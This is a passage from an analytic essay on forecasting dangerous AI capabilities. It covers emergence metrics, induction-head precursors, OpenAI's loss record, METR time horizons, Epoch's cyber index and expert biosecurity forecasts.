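Between the first row and the second, the model gets only two more steps right on average, but its score rises about tenfold. A tester who gave the weakest model 50 such tasks would more likely than not see no successes, and might conclude that it lacked the ability. Recording whether each step was right would have allowed the tester to predict the rise in score.

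The metric argument explains how steady progress can look like a leap, and it suggests giving partial credit, as AISI does when it counts the steps an agent completes on The Last Ones. But an attacker usually needs every step. A chain of exploits with one failed step doesn't give anyone control of a machine, so the danger can still rise suddenly even if the underlying skill rises smoothly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his co-authors were making a claim about predictability and didn't object to such measures in themselves.

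The p²⁰ estimate also simplifies how agents work by treating the 20 steps as independent. A good agent notices a mistake and goes back, which makes success more likely than p²⁰, but one early misunderstanding can ruin every later step. Giving partial credit requires knowing the steps, which is difficult for an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

Some jumps in ability still appear when performance is measured continuously. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values. On both measures, as with accuracy, performance improved markedly only once loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found jumps on MMLU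 and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, using a continuous measure.

There are also tasks that a small model cannot do. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that requires a minimum number of them. A model with too few layers will fail the puzzle whichever metric is used. This shows that real jumps in ability are possible, as Schaeffer and his co-authors had allowed, but because the puzzle is artificial, it gives little indication of how often they happen in practice.

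Whether all this counts as emergence depends partly on the definition. Evaluators mostly need to know whether anything they can measure in today's models changes before the ability appears.

### Predicting an ability from weaker models

The many models that developers have already released are one possible source of such a signal. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which Snell and colleagues note use correlations across many model families. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the scores. Some developers need more computation than others to reach the same level on those factors. But if models with similar factors also do about equally well on a harder task, researchers can fit one curve to all the families without training any models.

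The curve of a model's success rate against its general ability is S-shaped. Suppose, for example, that each step up in general ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Its success rate then goes from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. This looks like a leap on an ordinary graph, but testers can predict the later values from the first few if they can measure them. Measuring a success rate of 0.1% accurately takes thousands of attempts, so other researchers have worked on higher-resolution metrics.

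The method assumes that the next model will resemble earlier ones. A model trained intensively on hacking could be far better at it than its general scores suggest. And if every existing model scores no better than chance, there is no upward trend to fit a curve to.

Snell and colleagues tackled that last problem. They wanted to predict when a model would start to solve a task from a few examples in its prompt, using only models that could not yet do so. They described performance with a flat line that bends upwards:

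Score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how fast the score rises after that. While L is higher than E, the score stays at B.

They then fine-tuned weaker models on the task and found that the bend moved. Fine-tuned models showed the ability at a higher loss, meaning earlier in their development, and more training examples moved the bend further. This gave the researchers a way to locate it for ordinary models:

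1. Take copies of a model saved at several points during its training, and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples.
2. Find how E depends on the number of examples, D, by fitting the curve E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tried this on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school math problems in GSM8K. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value each time. In some cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

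Predicting abilities at four times the computation is useful, but a new frontier model may use far more than four times the computation of the last one. The researchers also used benchmarks on which larger models had already shown the jump, so they were predicting a known result. To predict a dangerous ability, testers would need worked examples, often several hundred. Those might be easy to find for hacking challenges, but collecting them for biological weapons would itself be hazardous. The prediction also concerns what a model can do straight after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, while developers now get much of their progress from the reinforcement learning that follows.

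### Warning signs inside the model

Comparing weaker and stronger models gives a rough idea of how much training an ability needs. Some researchers have since tried to predict when an ability will appear during a single training run by watching the model's internal components form.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) forecasts the emergence of induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Marsh" and the name "Ottoline" comes up again, an induction head makes "Marsh" more likely. To find the right place in the story, it relies on another component, the previous-token head, which marks each word with the one before it. The previous-token head therefore has to form first, and Howe used it as an early warning sign for induction heads.

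Howe trained 30 very small models on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The ability to copy repeated text appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the run. The order in which the alarm went off across seeds almost exactly matched the order in which the ability appeared. An alarm based on training loss ordered the seeds just as well, but its median warning was 50 steps, so in effect it detected the ability as it appeared.

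An alarm that went off in every run would also precede every arrival of the ability, so Howe tested for false alarms using runs in which the ability could not appear. Ten used a language without repetition, so the models gained nothing by copying, and five used models with a single layer, which cannot form an induction head. Three more accompanied the first blind test. The alarm did not go off in any of the 18 runs. By the calculation for repeated failures, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

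For the blind test, Howe fixed in advance the rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did so in all ten new models, which had a wider design and were trained on less repetitive text. In a second blind test with a different artificial language, the prediction was correct for nine out of ten models.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the previous-token head had no use in a language without repetition and so never formed. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous word helped for another reason, and blocked the copying ability again. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. A stricter alarm, which also required the model to show some early sign of copying, did not go off in any of the project's 33 blocked runs, including those ten.

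Howe also found that the fixed gap of about 975 steps was partly luck, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival. Howe predicted that the ability would arrive at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm sounded, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it would arrive between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule held in all five runs of a third blind test.

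The order of events also holds in larger models. In seven series of public models from three families, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion weights and found a more general internal signal that rose one or two checkpoints before induction heads formed. However, the signal also rose for other components, so researchers needed a separate test to tell which ability was about to appear.

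Induction heads are an easy case because researchers already knew by 2022 what has to form before them. Most of the abilities that worry evaluators have no known precursor, and writing an exploit probably depends on many components. Howe could also train more than a hundred small models on one consumer graphics card, while a frontier developer trains one very large model and has no blocked version to check the alarm against. Howe acknowledges these gaps and suggests that developers build a library of blocked runs. That seems practical for small models, but it would not show which component to watch.

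### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Loss is easier to track than any internal component, but developers rarely publish it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The record covers how well 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that OpenAI's models typically gave to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

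Under a scaling law, loss should instead fall by a little less each year if computation grows by the same factor every year, because there is less left to remove. If computation had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year for loss to fall seven times as fast on the same curve. So either OpenAI's models moved to a better curve, the earlier ones had fallen behind what OpenAI could have achieved, or the measurements are misleading. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against computation.

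In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw thinks that most of the break came from catching up, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The record fits this explanation fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though nearly three years separate them. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had already reached about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. If gw is right, loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. But according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

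Part of the break could also come from the measurement, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that the test data is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. This can't explain a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the break look larger. The test also consists entirely of code, so training on a larger share of code could lower the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

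Whatever its cause, the break would have made any forecast based on the old trend inaccurate. Loss fell by about 0.12 between February and late November 2026, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A forecaster who expected some ability to appear at a particular loss in 2031 could have been right about the loss but wrong about the date by five years. Forecasts that extend trends in released models' scores carry the same risk.

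The link between loss and ability is no more certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Snell and colleagues' method could in principle make such predictions, but an error of 0.1 nats is large. The loss on OpenAI's fitted trend fell by less than that between GPT-3.5 and the beginning of 2026, although losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable.

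Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is concerned that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems.

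Developers can still use loss to decide when to test. If OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities every six months, its loss would once have fallen by about 0.011 between tests. At the new rate, it would fall by 0.078, as much as it used to fall in three and a half years. A developer could instead repeat the tests each time loss falls by a set amount. It could also repeat them at intervals during reinforcement learning, when loss can't be used to predict new abilities.

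## Extending trends to the next generation of models

Few outsiders see a developer's loss curve, but anyone can test the models it releases. Forecasters plot the scores of those models against their release dates and extend the line to future models. Most forecasters use the length of the tasks a model can complete, or an index that combines many benchmarks, because a score on a single benchmark can't rise above 100%.

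### Computing a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures task length by how long a human expert takes. METR had noticed that agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. The time a human expert takes also predicted well whether a model would succeed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

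1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating and make sure the agent had enough tokens.
3. Software fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
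4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR also reads off an 80% horizon.

One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. If k is 1 and H is four hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks (so its 80% horizon is one hour), 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

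A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

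The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can score them. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only by using tasks that the model often fails, and it had few such tasks left by early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

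With the curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 71% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would complete 83%. If METR tested both on 31 tasks of that length, the margin of error on each result would be 13 to 16 percentage points, so METR couldn't reliably tell which model was better. METR labelled measurements above 16 hours on this task set as unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

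The human times are uncertain too. METR treats them as exact and ignores failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without these simplifications. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and bias the doubling time.

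### What the doubling time implies

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start. The table shows what happens to a model family that starts at one working week.

| Time from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 working weeks | 10 working weeks |
| Two years | 11 working weeks | About 100 working weeks |

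In two years, models could complete projects that take a person a few months if the slower trend continues, or about two years if the faster one does.

An error in the starting horizon affects a forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the forecast is too early by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. That gap stays the same however far ahead you look, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows.

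The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Progress may well have sped up, but part of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. The old task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, compared with 131 for the new one. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

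*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a similar rate on a separate set of tasks. It estimates that horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. But its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 38 hours, is roughly three times METR's. A language model estimated how long the WeirdML tasks would take humans, so the horizons are less reliable than their growth rate.

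*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a straight line. METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier, and once it assumes this type of curve, a model that solves one more task will tend to continue the trend. This helps explain why progress looks exponential, but not why a doubling takes months rather than years, or why different sets of tasks give similar rates. The paper also points out that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. That is a bigger problem for forecasters, because the trend may be a poor guide to abilities that developers aren't working on.

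### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on November 20. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of the results and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

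Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In another, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to rate.

News accounts of those ratings don't quite agree. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both of Newsroom America's statements could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful. In that case, the models improved considerably in a year but still didn't produce a test that METR found useful.

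Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Software can score a thousand coding tasks overnight, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and two experts may disagree about it.

Ease of checking also affects how fast models improve, because reinforcement learning works best when software can quickly check whether an answer is right. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, but these measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. It found no similar acceleration on a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools, although the earlier data covered only about a year.

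Evaluators therefore can't assume that every dangerous capability follows the same trend. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so hacking is probably among the abilities that improve fastest. Planning a long research programme and developing a weapon in a laboratory both give much slower and less certain feedback.

### Capability indices

Measuring a model's time horizon requires data on how long people take to complete the tasks, which is expensive to collect. An index can instead use benchmark scores that developers and testers already publish. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

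The usual method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software then looks for the numbers that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

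Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and a is 1. On an easy benchmark of difficulty 0, they score 95% and 98% and look about equally good. On a benchmark of difficulty 4, they score 27% and 50%. An index that includes both benchmarks can therefore separate models that have saturated the easy one. It can't if every benchmark is easy, so someone has to keep making harder ones.

A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, including any unusual skill at hacking, so evaluators interested in cyberattacks need an index made from cyber benchmarks.

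### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI built such an index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits. It drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line later models were. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, a model that good at exploits would have arrived around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

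Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges, and SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic benchmark in which models exploit programs that manage money on the Ethereum blockchain. ExploitGym includes flaws that nobody can exploit in the required way, so Epoch AI set the benchmark's maximum possible score at 65%, but any maximum of 50% or more would have given much the same result.

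The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts at each task. Some allow one, while SCONE-Bench allows eight and OpenAI's ranges allow 16. The index can handle this if every model gets the same number of attempts, because extra attempts just make a benchmark easier. Missing data is harder to deal with. AISI didn't publish the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed on Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI couldn't include that result, even though Mythos Preview was the only model to finish the range.

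Epoch AI couldn't measure the discovery of flaws in the same way, because it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Such a benchmark is hard to build. Evaluators can test exploitation by choosing a known flaw and letting software check whether the attack works, but to test discovery fairly they need to know every flaw in the code. Otherwise, they can't tell what share the model found, and someone has to check whether each unexpected report is real.

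Epoch AI relied instead on the jump in serious flaws that organisations recorded in the spring of 2026, which may partly reflect the extra money spent on the search. The startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws. To measure the improvement in finding flaws, testers would have to give older and newer models the same code and budget.

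*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection to all these charts, which is that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but moving from 20 to 30 on a capability index may be a much smaller or much larger improvement than moving from 120 to 130. The objection doesn't affect rankings, so Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5. But a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, and then the seven-month lead would change.

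### Models that outsiders can't see

Trend lines drawn from released models are out of date, because developers have stronger models that they haven't released. The lag matters most when progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

The main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Including unreleased models makes it much harder to believe that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump at Mythos, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

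Outsiders can't check most of the case for this. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index in 2026 represents the same improvement as a point in 2024.

### How trend forecasts have done

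Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which he had found reasonably compelling. If they had been right, models could have had a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of little more than two. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate but far too slowly to reach eight hours by August.

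The next forecast erred in the other direction. On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

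METR soon estimated that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the January forecast much too conservative. The estimate was still below 24 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would have meant almost no progress since Opus 4.5, while the upper end was far beyond Cotra's 80th percentile. But with ten months left in the year, even a modest doubling rate would take a 12-hour horizon past 24 hours.

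Cotra seems to have been right to revise. If the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours by November, they had reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. These forecasts are often hard to judge because models saturate the test before the deadline and its replacement measures something slightly different.

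AI research hasn't slowed down either, though some people expected it to. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

One response is to extend the acceleration as well as the trend. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To illustrate, suppose the current doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 3.6/0.3, or 12 months, so the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite after one year. If each doubling takes only 10% less time, this happens after three years.

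No real system can have an infinite horizon, and shortages of computing power or slow experiments could stop the acceleration much earlier. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how much the projected date depends on the assumed acceleration. A few months of data isn't enough to distinguish 10% from 30%, but the two assumptions give dates two years apart.

### Benchmarks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that these trends greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from models' index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.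 OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend lines implied, so the gap was widening.

The OpenAI data comes from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours, compared with a working week in METR's update.

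Part of the gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. The professionals it hires are skilled but new to the project, so they have to learn the code first. An OpenAI researcher who has worked on the same code for two years may finish in two hours what would take a contractor several days. METR would call that a task of several days. If the horizon were based on the researcher's time, it would be much shorter for the same agent performance.

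Other parts of the gap reflect real weaknesses. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations and on things nobody has written down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly written for a company to use.

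Naam's finding that the gap is growing is harder to interpret. Employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, is more optimistic about how fast models will catch up. Todd accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to check, but argues that it is improving quickly at them and is only a couple of years behind. This is compatible with Naam's main figure, a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If workplace horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, they would reach today's benchmark level by about the middle of 2028. If they grow more slowly, as Naam's data suggests, it will take longer. Todd and Naam disagree mainly about the growth rate, and a few more rounds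 of data from the same companies, on the same kinds of task, could settle much of that disagreement.

Whether benchmark or workplace horizons better measure a dangerous capability depends on the threat. A hacker attacking an unfamiliar network has little inside knowledge and can see whether an exploit works, much like the people and agents in METR's tests. Benchmark horizons are probably a reasonable guide to that danger, except that the tests have no active defenders. But Google's threshold for automated AI research requires AI to do all the work of a team, including the parts that depend on judgment and years of shared context. Workplace horizons are more relevant there, and a developer that relied on benchmarks could expect to cross the threshold much earlier than it actually would.

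## Expert forecasts, safety margins and warning time

Trend lines can suggest when models will reach a given benchmark score, but anyone deciding how to respond also needs to know how much danger models with that score would add. Benchmarks don't measure this, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. Developers then have to work out how early they need a warning to act in time.

### Expert estimates of biological risk

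The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes its 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

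The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. In a scenario where AI let half of all non-experts make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Estimates like these allow a rough calculation of what safeguards are worth. In that scenario, safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average. A government could compare this with the cost of screening DNA orders.

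But experts have been badly wrong about when such abilities would arrive. Most survey participants thought models would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. A second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

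A literal reading of the study, which implies that the median expert should now put the annual risk at 1.5%, is probably too simple. An expert who imagines a model matching top virologists may also imagine it guiding novices through laboratory work, and models turned out to be much worse at that than forecasters expected.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted for the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the participants with access to models to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For participants without access, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% with models and 30% without, and the superforecasters' were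 the most accurate, at 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so this doesn't establish that superforecasters are generally better at such predictions.

In the first study, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test, and in the second they overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. A developer therefore can't correct for both mistakes by assuming that experts always underestimate or always overestimate models.

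The trial changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so any calculation that uses only the median leaves out much of the disagreement.

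Parry and colleagues also asked about trials that nobody has run yet. If 25% of novices with models and 5% of those without succeeded in a future trial, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. With forecasts like this, a government can decide before the trial how it would respond to such a result.

### Forecasts without a track record

Forecasts of AI progress in general are harder to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, while the four RAND researchers named as authors directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

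The main criticism is that too few forecasts have reached their deadlines. Without a record of results, nobody can tell whether the events a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, different wording could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

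Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and agreeing in advance what evidence would force a change of plan. One of their suggested triggers is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's November estimate of about one working week is right, the length of project that models can complete would have to double once or twice to reach that point. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes dramatically before 2030.

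### How long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed

A trigger works only if someone notices that a model has reached it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay in noticing. They place abilities on a single scale from harmless to extremely dangerous, and assume that tests can miss an ability but never raise a false alarm. The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

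If the tests are equally good at every level, the chance that evaluators have noticed a crossing is:

P = 1 − e^(−k·x)

Here x is how far the AI has moved past the threshold, and k is the sensitivity of the tests. If k is 2, evaluators have an 86% chance of noticing by the time the AI is one step past the threshold. If k is 0.5, the chance is 39%.

Bova and colleagues gave an example with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. Sensitive tests detected the crossing after half a step of AI progress on average. Tests with a quarter of the sensitivity took about one and a half steps and had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing.

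Bova and colleagues then supposed that evaluators had few tests for anything above level 6. The less sensitive set of tests had a 40% chance of missing the crossing, while the more sensitive set still had only about a 10% chance. But when they moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Developers of cyber tests face a similar problem when models saturate the hardest tests available.

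Testing only for the most severe dangers doesn't solve the problem either. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, evaluators learned little as the AI approached the threshold, and the average delay grew by about one step. They recommend splitting the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The delays are measured in steps of AI progress, so their length in months depends on how fast AI improves. If each step is one doubling of the time horizon and a doubling takes 3.6 months, half a step is about two months and one and a half steps are more than five. If a doubling takes seven months, both delays last nearly twice as long but cover the same amount of AI progress.

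How often evaluators test also matters. Suppose they test every T months, and each round has a chance s of catching an ability that is already there. If the ability appears at a random time between rounds, the average delay is:

Delay = T × (1/s − 1/2)

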